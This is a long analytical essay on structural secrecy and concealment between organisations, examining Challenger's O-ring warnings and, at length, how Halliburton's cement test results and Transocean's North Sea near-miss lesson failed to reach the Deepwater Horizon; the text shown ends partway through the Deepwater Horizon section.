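# Structural secrecy between contractors, operators and regulators: Deepwater Horizon, the 737 MAX, medical devices and AI

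## What structural secrecy is and how to look for it between organisations

Structural secrecy, a term from the sociology of organisations, is ignorance that comes from the way organisations divide work, pass on information and answer to regulators, without anyone having to hide anything. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, in unusually cold weather, with a flaw in its rocket boosters that engineers had been writing memos about for years. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

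Others have since used the idea outside spaceflight. NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts in England, applies it to hospitals. The same problem, where somebody had a warning that never reached anyone able to act on it, comes up with the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the Boeing 737 MAX, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, Olympus's duodenoscopes and, more recently, AI models that one company trains and another sells.

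### Where the ignorance comes from

Vaughan defines structural secrecy, in the wording that NHS Providers quotes, as the way patterns of information, the structure and processes of organisations, and their relations with regulators "systematically undermine the attempt to know and interpret situations". Challenger shows all three. The shuttle's boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas, the second as a backup. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the project. Neither expected hot gas to touch the rings, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981.

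Information loses detail as it moves up an organisation. As Vaughan points out in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), executive summaries work by leaving things out, and rules that guarantee wide distribution can backfire by producing paperwork that nobody reads. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior reviewers relied on briefings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the 1986 loss, found that most problem reports on the joint still coded it as a part with a backup, years after the official list of critical parts had reclassified it as having none.

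When a large organisation divides its work, people in one part mostly cannot see what people in another are doing, and specialised language can keep them from understanding it when they try. In 1978 and 1979 a branch chief at Marshall signed two memos criticising the joint design, but as far as the Presidential Commission could tell, Thiokol never received either. Thiokol's engineers were also worried. The Online Ethics Center reproduces an interoffice memo on O-ring erosion that one of them, Roger Boisjoly, addressed to the company's vice-president for engineering in July 1985.

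Most of what regulators know comes from the people they regulate. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that NASA's internal safety organisation got its money and authority from the agency it was checking and could not run its own tests, while an outside safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally. At Marshall, the head of quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center in Houston submitted the change that ended Marshall's duty to report flight-safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers, who were based at Johnson. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system.

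### Concealment and normalization of deviance

Concealment means deliberately withholding or misstating information that another party needs or is owed. The ordinary sense of "secrecy" is much closer to concealment than to structural secrecy. *Legitimating Organizational Secrecy* quotes the philosopher Sissela Bok's 1982 definition of secrecy as "intentional concealment of information or knowledge". Structural secrecy does not meet that definition.

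Vaughan calls deliberate secrecy "individual secrecy" and denies that it explains Challenger. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that she first took the launch for a typical case of managers breaking safety rules to meet a schedule, but concluded after working through the records that the supposed violations were consistent with NASA's rules. Her claim that nobody broke any rule is hard to square with the Presidential Commission's finding that Marshall had failed to meet a written requirement to tell Houston about a formal constraint on launching. The two accounts are closer on intent. The Commission wrote that Jesse Moore, the NASA headquarters official who chaired the final launch reviews, was "not being intentionally deceived" but was "obviously misled".

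Some events are hard to classify. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised by teleconference against flying below 53°F. The company then muted the line for a private discussion, in which four managers overrode the engineers, and came back recommending launch. People at the other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at the other end were preparing to cancel. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, treats the muted line as structural secrecy. That seems plainly right for the engineers' ignorance of their allies. The managers' silence about their own engineers is harder to classify, because they knew of the objection and NASA had every reason to want to hear it.

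Normalization of deviance, Vaughan's better-known idea, is the gradual acceptance of an anomaly (an observation that departs from what the design or the rules predict) as normal because earlier occurrences did no great harm. It happens among people who have the information, whereas structural secrecy affects the people around them who do not. When a booster came back with a damaged ring, engineers at Marshall and Thiokol looked for a local cause, fixed it and judged the damage to be within acceptable risk. The rings on the next flights often came back undamaged. Over several years, the engineers came to accept more damage.

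Each process reinforces the other. Once the engineers had classed erosion as acceptable, they had no reason to report it upwards as a danger, and NASA's safety staff heard only about problems that the engineers had defined as serious. The reviewers above them saw a reassuring analysis and approved the flight, which strengthened the engineers' belief that the erosion was acceptable. The same structure can also make deliberate concealment easier. A manager can bury a result more easily where nobody expects to see the whole file, and can later point to the structure as an innocent explanation.

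Accounts differ on what failed to get through. According to the Presidential Commission, the people who made the launch decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings, and would very probably have stopped if they had known all the facts. Vaughan says that everyone at the agency knew about the problem and its history, and that the structure obscured only how serious it was. Moore's testimony partly supports both accounts. At a review in the summer of 1985 he had heard about the erosion and the remedy, a higher pressure in the leak test. Nobody told him that the joints between segments had no backup, or that the higher pressure was probably blowing holes in the putty that protected the rings, and these two details showed how serious the damage was. When looking for structural secrecy elsewhere, it helps to distinguish missing facts from a missing sense of their seriousness, because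 a company can truthfully say that it passed on a test result while the people who received it had no idea that it mattered.

### Turner, and the trouble with hindsight

The British sociologist Barry Turner looked for the causes of disasters in the gaps between groups before Vaughan did. His *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) described warnings that exist before a disaster but are scattered among groups that do not put them together. Vaughan begins her own history of research on systemic failure with this book. Turner wrote of "failures of foresight", in which people could in principle have foreseen the disaster, but their beliefs about the world and their norms about what counts as a hazard led them to overlook the early signs. He found these failures both inside organisations and in the relations between them.

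The obvious objection is that all this is easy to say afterwards. An investigator who knows the outcome also knows which facts to pull from which files, and together those facts look like an obvious warning. Nobody had them together at the time. The shuttle came back from every mission with anomalies on many of its parts, and nearly all of them led to nothing. Safeguard's *When concerns are blocked* confidently claims that major accident inquiries show that the knowledge needed to prevent the accident existed somewhere in the system, and so all accidents are preventable if we speak to the right people. But inquiries examine only accidents, and the files on flights that landed safely may well contain equally alarming memos.

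Vaughan designed her method to address this objection. She told Davies that she put off interviewing NASA's staff for years because she expected hindsight to distort their memories, and that she worked first from documents written at the time. In them she found signals that had not looked like danger to the engineers who received them. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by flights with less or none, which suggested that the fix had worked. Some were weak, because the damage, though beyond the accepted limits, occurred in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Others had become routine, occurring so often that the engineers took the repetition as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

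This is a good answer to the charge that the engineers were reckless, but a weaker defence of the organisations. After the accident, two of the Presidential Commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found that cold and damage were linked. Vaughan accepts this and says the engineers did have the data to convince NASA, though they believed they had too little. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of quality assurance, told the Commission that his staff also had the data on the worsening O-ring record, and that once assembled it "just jumps off the page at you". He said this in hindsight, but spotting trends was a standard part of his office's job, and nobody there had done it.

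The concept survives this objection, but it should be used more sparingly. The evidence for it is strongest when someone reached the alarming conclusion before the accident but it did not reach others, and weakest when only the investigators ever reached it. Challenger falls in between. Thiokol's engineers recommended against the launch, which was a very clear warning, yet by Vaughan's account all but one of them left the teleconference expecting more damage to the boosters but not a catastrophe.

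### Questions to put to each case

Vaughan's example involves one agency and its contractor. NASA did most of its engineering in-house during the Apollo programme but relied on contractors for the shuttle. Many engineers who had once handled the hardware moved to desks, where they oversaw other companies' work through paperwork and an immense new body of rules. Two separate companies usually have still less in common. They have no shared superior who can order a file opened, so a contract or statute often determines who may see what.

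Six questions help to find where the knowledge went.

1. What did anyone know before the accident? Documents from the time count for more than memories, and a measurement is a different thing from a judgement that the measurement was dangerous.
2. Who held it? "The company knew" sometimes means that one engineer did.
3. Who needed it? These are the people who could have stopped the work, changed the design or warned the users.
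4. What channel ran between them? It might be a reporting form, a clause in a contract, a legal duty, a regular meeting, or nothing at all.
5. Why did it stop where it did? Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, sorts the information failures behind disasters into epistemic blind spots, risk denial and structural impediment, and only the last of these is clearly a matter of structure.
6. Did anyone withhold it on purpose? A yes requires evidence that the person knew the information and knew that somebody else needed it or had a right to it.

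The launch constraint that the Commission and Vaughan disagree about shows how the questions work, and how the last one can be hard to answer. In 1985 a booster came back from a flight with its main O-ring eroded to a depth of 0.171 inches, when engineers had projected at most 0.070, and its backup ring was damaged too. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on later launches and then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. Neither Moore nor Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme in Houston, knew about this, though both needed to. The news could have reached them through two channels, the written rule that project offices must report such constraints to Houston and the reviews before each flight. On why it stopped at Marshall, the Presidential Commission found that managers there believed they had ample margin to fly with eroded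 rings, provided the leak test used the higher pressure.

Whether Mulloy held anything back is a separate question. When the Commission's chairman asked him whom he had told about the O-ring problem, he answered, "Everyone, sir." The commissioners found it disturbing that headquarters had never learned through the reviews how serious the concern was, and that the review papers for Challenger's last flight did not mention the O-rings.

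## Deepwater Horizon: cement test results between Halliburton and BP

On the evening of 20 April 2010, a blowout (an uncontrolled flow of oil and gas) from the unfinished Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico caused an explosion aboard the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that had drilled it. Eleven men died. The rig sank two days later, and the well leaked oil into the sea for 87 days. Cement at the bottom of the well should have kept the oil and gas out. In the ten weeks before the accident, the cement contractor, Halliburton, had tested the mixture four times in its laboratory, and at least three of the tests had failed. BP, which was in charge of the well, had received one of the four results.

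BP, the operator, held the main lease, designed the well, dealt with the regulator, and hired and oversaw the contractors. Transocean owned the rig and employed its crew. Halliburton supplied the cement, and its Sperry division monitored data from the well.

BP's contract with Halliburton divided responsibility for the cement. Judge Carl Barbier described the terms in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), his ruling in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana on who was to blame for the blowout. Halliburton had to recommend a slurry (the liquid mix of cement, water and additives), test it, and pump it once BP approved. BP agreed to take the recommendations "as opinions only" and had to decide for itself whether the slurry suited the well. BP's own guidance for its engineers called reliance on a contractor's expertise "unacceptable". BP was therefore responsible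 for judging the cement, but it needed measurements from Halliburton's laboratory to do so.

### Foamed cement and the stability test

To seal the bottom of a well, the crew lowers a steel pipe, called the casing, into the hole and pumps cement down inside it, out at the end and up into the gap between pipe and rock. The rock at Macondo was fragile. On 4 April it cracked, and all the drilling fluid the crew was pumping down escaped into it. A heavy column of cement might have cracked it again. This strengthened the case for injecting nitrogen into the slurry as it went down the well, which BP and Halliburton had been planning since February. The bubbles would lower the slurry's density from 16.7 to 14.5 pounds per gallon.

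Foamed cement works only if the bubbles stay small, separate and evenly spread until it hardens. If they merge, the hardened cement can let oil and gas through. To test for this, a technician whips the slurry with air in a sealed blender, pours the foam into a plastic cylinder, lets it set, and measures the density of the solid cement at the top and bottom. At Macondo both densities should have been 14.5 pounds per gallon. If the bottom is denser than the top, the bubbles have usually risen. If the two densities match but are well above the target, gas has escaped or the laboratory never got enough of it into the slurry. The American Petroleum Institute, which publishes the procedure, lists the signs of instability but sets no numerical limit, so someone has to judge how much instability is acceptable.

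This slurry could fail because its dry cement contained a defoamer, an additive that breaks up bubbles. The rig was carrying the cement left over from BP's previous well, and Halliburton recommended using it, although its own internal procedures advised against putting a defoamer in foamed cement. In December 2009 Jesse Gagliano, the Halliburton engineer who designed the Macondo slurry, had emailed BP engineers Mark Hafle and Brian Morel that leftover cement on another rig could not be used for foaming because it contained the same defoamer. At Macondo he added a surfactant, a chemical that helps bubbles hold. An expert witness for the US government testified that enough surfactant can overcome a defoamer, but that the defoamer made testing more important. Barbier found that BP knew the defoamer was there and had the financial incentive to use the old cement, which it had already bought and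 would have had to pay to dispose of.

### Four tests

Halliburton's laboratory in Broussard, Louisiana, ran the foam stability test twice in February and twice in April. President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later obtained the results, and its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, published them in the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011).

| Test (2010) | Top, pounds per gallon (target 14.5) | Bottom, pounds per gallon (target 14.5) | Retarder, gallons per sack | Conditioning before foaming | Did BP have it before the job? |
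|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 16.8 | 17.6 | 0.20 | none | No |
| 17 February | 15.9 | 15.9 | 0.20 | 2 hours | Yes |
| 13 April | 15.7 | 15.1 | 0.08 | 1.5 hours | No |
| 18 April | 15.0 | 15.0 | 0.08 or 0.09 | 3 hours | No |

Retarder is a chemical that slows the setting of cement, and conditioning means keeping the slurry moving and warm before foaming it. Bartlit's team judged the February tests and the 13 April test clear failures. The 18 April result is arguable, and might count as stable because the two ends of the sample had the same density and were only half a pound per gallon too heavy. But if the laboratory could not make the foam any lighter, the American Petroleum Institute's advice was to redesign the slurry.

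The text of Bartlit's report gives the retarder dose in the 18 April test as 0.08 gallons per sack, but its summary table gives 0.09. The difference matters because the mixture pumped into the well contained 0.09. If the text is right, Halliburton never tested the foam stability of the mixture it pumped. The trade magazine ENR reported in *Halliburton Rebuts Contention It Botched Gulf Mud Mix* that the company admitted this, which supports the lower figure.

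### What reached BP

On 8 March Gagliano emailed BP about the plan for cementing one section of casing and attached a laboratory report on the February tests. He included the failed test of 17 February and left out a worse result from four days earlier. The report also wrongly stated that the laboratory had not conditioned the slurry. On the same day one of BP's in-house cementing experts warned Morel that foaming cement in a well full of oil-based drilling fluid "presents some significant stability challenges", because the oil destabilises the foam. This warning gave BP good reason to look closely at the failed test.

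On 1 April, Morel asked Halliburton to begin testing for the final casing. He called the job important and said that BP's engineers "need to have the data well in advance". Gagliano answered within the day that he had already run pilot tests and would run more when samples arrived from the rig. He attached the February report again.

The 13 April test finished on or about 15 April with a bad result. On 17 April Gagliano sent Morel and two colleagues two new laboratory reports, neither with a foam stability result. His covering email was about the cement's thickening time, which BP and Halliburton were then adjusting. Morel replied that he would prefer more retarder, "with the added risk of having issues with the nitrogen". He evidently understood that extra retarder could destabilize the foam.

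The laboratory began its last test in the early hours of 18 April. The crew finished pumping the cement at 12:35 a.m. on 20 April, and the well blew out that night. Gagliano sent BP the last result on 26 April but never sent the result of the 13 April test.

### Where the results stopped

Halliburton had not yet sent BP three of the four results when the crew pumped the cement. BP learned of results only through the laboratory reports that Gagliano attached to emails, and a report did not show whether the laboratory had run other tests. Morel noticed that results were late and complained to Hafle that Gagliano had "waited until the last minute", leaving no time to adjust the slurry. BP had already asked Halliburton to take Gagliano off the job, and on the day of the blowout BP's engineers were still emailing about how to handle him until he was replaced. Bartlit's team found that they neither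 double-checked his work nor supervised him more closely while they waited.

The result BP did receive was hard to read. Halliburton gave the densities as specific gravity, the ratio to the density of water, rather than in pounds per gallon. On that scale, 15.9 pounds per gallon is about 1.9 and the target is about 1.74. The report had no pass mark, summary or overall verdict on the slurry. A reader who knew only that the top and bottom densities should match would have seen two identical numbers and assumed the slurry had passed. As with Moore and the O-rings, BP had the measurement, but nobody had told the company how serious the result was.

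BP had less excuse than Moore. It employed people who could read such a report, and it expected any drilling engineer to know how to design a cement job. The warning from its own expert had arrived on the same day as the result. Foamed slurry had also already failed to perform properly on a shallower section of casing in the same well. A BP engineer told Bartlit's team that Halliburton had blamed contamination, which he called a typical answer from a cementing contractor, and the team found no sign that BP then questioned the recipe. The team also concluded that nobody had asked the in-house expert to review it. When he saw it after the accident, the defoamer immediately surprised him. But Barbier, based on the evidence at trial, wrote that BP's cementing specialist, Erick Cunningham, had reviewed Halliburton's recommendation for the well. It is unclear from the two accounts whether BP's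 expert never saw the recipe before the accident or saw it and did not object.

A BP representative told Bartlit's team, "I think we didn't appreciate the importance of the foam stability tests," but Barbier found that BP did understand their importance and had specifically asked Gagliano for the results. Either way, BP let the job go ahead without a successful test.

BP had received a warning about Halliburton's reporting in 2007, when it hired Cemtech Consulting to review a foamed cement job Halliburton had done at Na Kika, another BP project in the Gulf. Cemtech found that Halliburton's first slurry for that job tended to separate and had needed redesigning. It described the laboratory's reports as "difficult to evaluate; often incomplete" and said they lacked supporting data. Cemtech thought the laboratory staff were good at running tests but had little experience evaluating the results.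 Bartlit's team found no sign that BP had pressed Halliburton, or BP's own engineers in the Gulf, to fix these problems.

BP knew in 2007 that information was failing to get through, because an audit it had commissioned described the same weaknesses that appeared again at Macondo. This differs from the usual case of structural secrecy, in which an organization doesn't know that information is failing to reach it.

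### Halliburton's defence and Chevron's tests

Halliburton disputes that its tests showed the slurry to be bad. Halliburton (2011) said that the February tests were pilot tests, run before anybody knew the final well conditions, and that the 13 April test was "irrelevant" because a laboratory technician had made an error. The company's lawyers have consistently said that the slurry passed the remaining test, on 18 April.

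It was unclear whether that test had finished in time. Halliburton at one point stated publicly that it took 48 hours, which would mean it ended after the crew had finished pumping. Eight months after the blowout, Halliburton's lawyers told Bartlit that they had found a computer log showing an automatic email to Gagliano at 4:14 p.m. on 19 April, more than three hours before the cement job began. The email reported that all the tests were "finished in lab".

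Bartlit's team conceded that the extra retarder in February could have made the slurry less stable than the final version, but replied that the February tests showed Halliburton's design at the time would fail in the well as BP then understood it, which was reason enough to change the design. Neither the team nor an independent expert could find the technician's alleged error in the document Halliburton cited. Even if the error was real, Halliburton was days from pumping the cement and did not have one good test result. The 18 April sample had spent three hours at 180 degrees before foaming, the longest conditioning of any test. Several industry experts thought this had made the test more likely to succeed, since rig crews usually foam the slurry without conditioning it. When asked to justify the practice, Halliburton cited a standard for cement without foam.

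The log was Halliburton's best evidence, but it proves little, because an automatic message can show only that a test had ended. Halliburton never claimed that any of its engineers had read the result before the cement was pumped. Richard Vargo, one of its cementing experts, testified at the National Commission's hearings in November 2010: "I don't think at this point I would choose to run this slurry."

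Chevron's cementing laboratory in Houston also retested the recipe for Bartlit's team, and the laboratory's team leader reported the results (Gardner (2010), in *Cement Testing Results*). Halliburton supplied cement and additives of the same kind as those on the rig but declined to explain exactly how its own laboratory had run the tests, so Chevron varied the preparation. It foamed some samples straight after mixing, conditioned one for 20 minutes and several for three hours, and in one test used cement direct from the manufacturer instead of Halliburton's sample. None of the nine tests produced a stable foam. In one of the three-hour tests, foam left standing in a measuring cylinder for two hours weighed 15.75 pounds per gallon at the top and 16.51 at the bottom. Solids often settled out of the slurry before foaming.

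Halliburton (2010) responded that Chevron's results raised questions. In an extract reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2010), it suggested that the materials might explain why those results differed from its own. This is possible, because dry cement can degrade in storage, but Halliburton had supplied the samples as representative. BP's investigators had earlier used a laboratory that had to test substitutes because Halliburton refused to provide its proprietary additives. WBUR (2010), the Boston public radio station, reported that Halliburton then criticised the results, saying that BP had not tested the correct formula.

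### Whether anybody hid the results

Some of this looks like concealment. Halliburton left out the worst February figure. In April it sent BP new laboratory reports that omitted a failed foam test completed two days earlier. Bartlit's team called this selective reporting and described Halliburton's staff as "choosing" not to report the less favourable results.

However, the February omission is weak evidence of an intention to deceive. The result that Gagliano did send was a clear failure, and he sent it twice. He had also told BP in writing about the trouble with the defoamer. An engineer trying to hide unstable cement would hardly have done either. He gave BP other bad news too, telling it that his computer model predicted gaps in the cement unless BP used 21 centralizers, the devices that hold the casing in the middle of the hole. BP used six, and according to HuffPost (2013), Gagliano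 testified at the trial that BP had rejected several of his recommendations.

The April omission is harder to excuse. Halliburton produced no witness to say that its staff believed at the time that a technician had spoiled the 13 April test, which would explain why they reran it and did not report the bad figure. Bartlit's team could not decide whether the people responsible for the slurry had missed the results or had seen them and thought them good enough. Barbier found that Gagliano "knew or should have known" that the results were questionable at best, but he did not decide which. Deliberate concealment would require that Gagliano knew. The evidence about the weeks before the blowout therefore supports the view that Halliburton was careless and BP did not check, but it does not rule out deliberate concealment.

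Halliburton's conduct after the accident was deliberate. It let Bartlit interview Gagliano and a cementing expert early on, but refused further interviews after the failed tests became public, saying these would be "adversarial depositions". Bartlit inferred that the missing information was unfavourable, which is reasonable, although a company facing many lawsuits has other reasons to keep its staff away from investigators.

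In 2013 Halliburton pleaded guilty to destroying evidence. According to the US Department of Justice, in *Halliburton Pleads Guilty to Destruction of Evidence*, a manager ordered computer simulations in May 2010 to compare 21 centralizers with six. They showed little difference, which undercut the argument that BP had ruined the cement by ignoring Halliburton's advice to use 21. The manager had the results destroyed, and the same thing happened in June with another employee. The sentencing judge, Jane Milazzo, noted that Halliburton had reported the misconduct itself and tried hard to recover the files. Halliburton told International Business Times UK, in *BP Gulf of Mexico Oil Spill*, that it had pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour, with a $200,000 fine and three years' probation. The simulations did not concern the cement foam and were run only after the blowout. Their destruction is good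 evidence of how Halliburton treated awkward results once it was under investigation, but it does not explain why BP did not get the April test.

### What the court decided

Barbier agreed that the slurry was unstable, attributed this to the defoamer and the extra retarder, and held both companies responsible. But he found that the unstable slurry had not caused the blowout. He concluded that the casing had broken near its lower end while BP's team was trying to close a set of valves in it. The cement ran out through the break and set where even a perfect mixture would not have sealed off the oil and gas. Three years earlier, Bartlit's team had thought that nobody might ever know exactly why the cement failed, and had listed the poor slurry among the things that raised the risk.

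He put 67 per cent of the fault on BP, 30 per cent on Transocean and 3 per cent on Halliburton, for its part in failing to notice on the night of the accident that the well was flowing. He called Halliburton's conduct over the cement "egregious" but could not assign legal fault for it, because the unstable foam had not caused the accident. BP asked him to amend the findings, and he refused (*Order As to BP's Motion to Amend the Phase One Findings* (2014)).

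Under Barbier's ruling, the cement would have failed even if BP had received all the test results, but the results might have changed what BP did next. A cement bond log, which uses sound to find where cement has set behind the casing, would have shown that the cement was in the wrong place. A crew from Schlumberger, another contractor, was waiting on the rig to run one. It would have taken 10 to 12 hours and cost roughly half a million dollars by a BP manager's estimate. Each extra day at the well cost BP about a million dollars. BP's plan called for the log only if drilling fluid was lost during the cement job, and none had been. Barbier thought BP already had ample reason to run the log, and counted the decision not to as a substantial cause of the blowout.

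On a conference call on the morning of 20 April, BP's John Guide, who led the team responsible for the well, asked whether they should run the cement log. No one on the call from BP, Transocean or Halliburton said yes, and BP sent the Schlumberger crew ashore. The remaining check was a pressure test that afternoon, which should have exposed the bad cement, but the people on the rig misread the results.

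## Deepwater Horizon: Transocean's earlier near miss and the misread pressure test

On 23 December 2009, four months before the blowout, another Transocean rig almost had the same accident. The Sedco 711 was working for Shell on the Bardolino field in the British North Sea, preparing a drilled well for production. A valve deep in the well had passed its tests and was holding back the oil and gas while the crew replaced the heavy drilling fluid, called mud, with seawater. Mud holds back oil and gas by its weight, and seawater weighs much less. The valve failed, the well began to flow, and mud came up over the rig floor.

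Fox News, relaying a Wall Street Journal story based on internal Transocean documents, reported that workers scrambled to the lifeboats as gas began to surround the rig. It was a near miss because the crew shut the well in time with the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on the seabed, and nobody was hurt. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported that nearly a tonne of mud went into the sea, and that the episode caused 11.2 days of extra work and cost Transocean more than £5 million.

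### Where the lesson went

Transocean took the near miss seriously. It prepared slides for a conference call in March 2010, warning that "tested barriers can fail" and that the good test result had "blinkered" the crew. In the slides, it also admitted that its well control manual did not properly cover replacing mud with a lighter fluid. Only North Sea toolpushers, who supervise the drill crews, were on the call.

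On 5 April, Transocean issued an advisory announcing changes to its well control handbook. Before replacing mud with another fluid, a crew would have to work out how much to pump and how fast, where the boundary between the fluids was at each moment, and what pressures to expect. Above all, it had to know when the well would become underbalanced, meaning that the fluid inside was too light to hold back the oil and gas. "Do not be complacent because the reservoir has been isolated and inflow tested," the company wrote. (An inflow test is another name for a negative pressure test.) But Transocean changed only the handbook's section on completion, the stage in which a crew prepares a drilled well for production. It posted the advisory in an online library open to the Deepwater Horizon's crew but never told them about it.

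Transocean issued a fuller advisory on 14 April, titled "Loss of Well Control During Upper Completion", but sent it only to the North Sea. The company's operations manager for the Gulf of Mexico later conceded that people who drill wells might not read something with that title.

Shell also knew about the near miss and reported it to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which wrote to Shell about its duties and accepted the corrective measures. Shell's investigation produced actions for Transocean and for Schlumberger, which also worked for BP at Macondo. Offshore Engineer's *Sedco 711*, a trade article that is very critical of the British regulator, notes that neither Shell nor the regulator published any details and that the story seems to have become public only in August 2010. It also asks why the regulator did not tell BP. Nothing in the British account suggests that the regulator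 had a routine way of doing so.

### Whether the warning arrived

Bartlit's team found no sign that anyone connected with the Deepwater Horizon had seen either advisory, and found that only North Sea staff took part in Transocean's calls about the near miss. Fox News, however, reported that the rig's crew "was warned" and that Transocean's executives discussed the near miss on calls with managers across a fleet of nearly 150 rigs. Transocean told a British parliamentary committee in December 2010 that it had issued the 5 April advisory to all its installations.

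These accounts conflict less than they seem to if "issued" means "posted online". In that case, the claim that the crew was warned is based on the existence of a memo, not on evidence of who opened it. Bartlit's team also had testimony from Paul Johnson, Transocean's manager for the rig. Asked whether he had known on 20 April that monitoring the volume of displaced fluid was not enough by itself, he answered, "No. I'm thinking hard and clear about this, no."

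The three men running the drill floor that night, Jason Anderson, Dewey Revette and Stephen Curtis, died in the explosion, so nobody can ask them whether they had read the advisory. Their conduct suggests that it had not reached them, since Bartlit's team found no evidence that the crew took any of the steps it set out. People do ignore advice they have read, but I would not say a crew had been warned just because an unannounced file existed.

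Transocean also said that the North Sea incident was irrelevant because it happened in a different sea, during a different phase of work, and involved a different kind of barrier failure. It added that there was no need to alert the crew because the advisory only restated good practice that they already knew. These two claims are hard to reconcile. The National Commission called the differences between the incidents "largely cosmetic". Both crews replaced mud with seawater while relying on a single barrier that they believed had passed its test, and they did it in a way that made it hard to compare the fluid going in with the fluid coming out. Both also explained away signs that the well was flowing.

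A more important difference than those Transocean named is that the Sedco 711's valve seems to have held during its test and failed later, while at Macondo the test itself went badly and the people on the rig took it for a success. A warning that tested barriers can fail would not have taught anyone to read the test, but it might have kept the crew watching the well afterwards. At about 9:30 p.m. on 20 April, Revette and Anderson noticed odd pressures, stopped the pumps and spent at least ten minutes puzzling over them. They apparently never did the simplest check, looking for fluid still coming out of the well with the pumps off. Bartlit's team concluded that they would have had plenty of time to close the blowout preventer if they had considered that the well might be flowing.

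### The negative pressure test

BP planned to have the Deepwater Horizon seal the Macondo well and leave it for another rig to complete. Disconnecting the riser, the mile-long pipe between the rig and the seabed, would remove the weight of the mud inside it from the well. A negative pressure test simulates that loss of weight while the crew can still put the mud back. Of the three pressure tests on the well, only this one could check the cement at the bottom.

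The crew pumps seawater down the drill pipe, the narrower pipe that runs from the rig into the well, until it has pushed the mud up past the blowout preventer. It then closes a thick rubber ring, the annular preventer, around the drill pipe. The ring seals off the heavy mud in the riser, so that only the weight of the seawater presses down on the well. The crew opens a valve at the top of the drill pipe to let out any trapped pressure, closes it when the gauge reads zero, and waits. The gauge stays at zero if the well is sealed and climbs if something is getting in.

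At Macondo it climbed three times. The figures in this table come from the reconstruction by Bartlit's team.

| Time, 20 April | What the crew did | Pressure on the drill pipe afterwards (psi) | Pressure if the well was sealed (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:53 p.m. | Closed the rubber ring | 2,325 | About 700 lower |
| 4:58 p.m. | Let pressure out, but could not get below 260 | 1,262 | 0 |
| 5:26 p.m. | Tightened the leaking ring, let pressure out to 0 | 773, and still rising when the crew opened the valve again | 0 |
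| 5:53 p.m. | Let pressure out to 0 through a second line | 1,400 | 0 |
| From about 7:15 p.m. | Watched the second line for 30 minutes; it stayed at 0 | 1,400 | 0 |

At 5:26 about 15 barrels of seawater came back. A calculation would have predicted three to five, but nobody had done one. Later analysis showed that 1,400 psi was roughly what the gauge would have read with no cement at the bottom of the well.

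The second line was the kill line, a narrow pipe from the rig to the blowout preventer. With its valve open, it connected to the same space as the drill pipe, so the two pressures should have matched, but one read zero and the other 1,400. The most likely explanation is a blockage. To separate the seawater from the mud, BP had used 454 barrels of leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock, more than twice the usual volume of such a buffer. Once the material had been through the well, BP could dump it at sea instead of paying to dispose of it as hazardous waste. M-I SWACO, the drilling-fluids contractor, had warned that it might congeal in narrow spaces. Some of it leaked below the rubber ring and may have clogged the kill line. A wrongly closed valve, leftover mud or frozen gas could also have blocked the line.

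### The "bladder effect"

Two BP well site leaders, Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, had the final say on the test. By their account, Anderson told them that the 1,400 psi came from a "bladder effect". He said the heavy mud in the riser was pressing down on the rubber ring, which passed the pressure to the water below, where it showed up on the drill pipe. "Bob and Don, this happens all the time," he reportedly said. Revette agreed that he had seen it before.

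Every expert whom Bartlit's team consulted said that there is no such effect. Even if there were, letting the fluid out would have removed the pressure, but the pressure kept coming back. Transocean disputes the story, which comes only from BP's notes of interviews with the two men and the testimony of a BP trainee who was in the room. The three accounts agree, though, and a week after the blowout Kaluza was still defending the theory in an email to his managers. Pat O'Bryan, who ran BP's drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, replied to the forwarded message with only several lines of question marks.

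Vidrine was uneasy enough to insist on repeating the test on the kill line, and he kept asking about the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it funny, but he then accepted the result. Kaluza told BP's investigators that if Anderson had seen the effect so many times, it must be real. Since the accident, Transocean has argued that its crew were tradesmen who could not be expected to interpret complicated results. BP's men therefore relied on the experience of a crew whose employer says it was not qualified to judge, and the crew could assume that BP was responsible for the final decision.

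Neither company had a standard procedure for the test or trained people to run it. Morel, who drafted BP's plan for leaving the well, left the test out of his first draft until a well site leader told him to add it. Kaluza, who was standing in for that leader and had never done the job on this rig, left it out of his briefing to the crew, and Transocean's senior manager aboard had to remind him. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the plan BP sent the crew on 16 April did not mention the test either. On the afternoon of the test, a mud engineer from M-I SWACO wrote the most detailed instructions anyone had, as part of working out how much fluid to pump, but they gave no expected pressures or pass/fail criteria.

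### What the engineers in Houston knew

BP's engineers onshore had reasons to distrust this cement that the people reading the gauges mostly did not have in front of them. Besides the foam and the shortage of centralizers, Bartlit's team lists the following:

- BP had not circulated the mud fully before cementing, to avoid cracking the fragile rock.
- BP had pumped less cement than normal.
- It had pumped the cement more slowly than normal.
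- The slurry was nearly as light as the mud it had to push out of the way.
- The crew had struggled to close a set of valves near the bottom of the casing, and pressures afterwards were unexpectedly low.
- BP's plan for leaving the well made this cement the only constant barrier while the crew replaced the mud in the riser.

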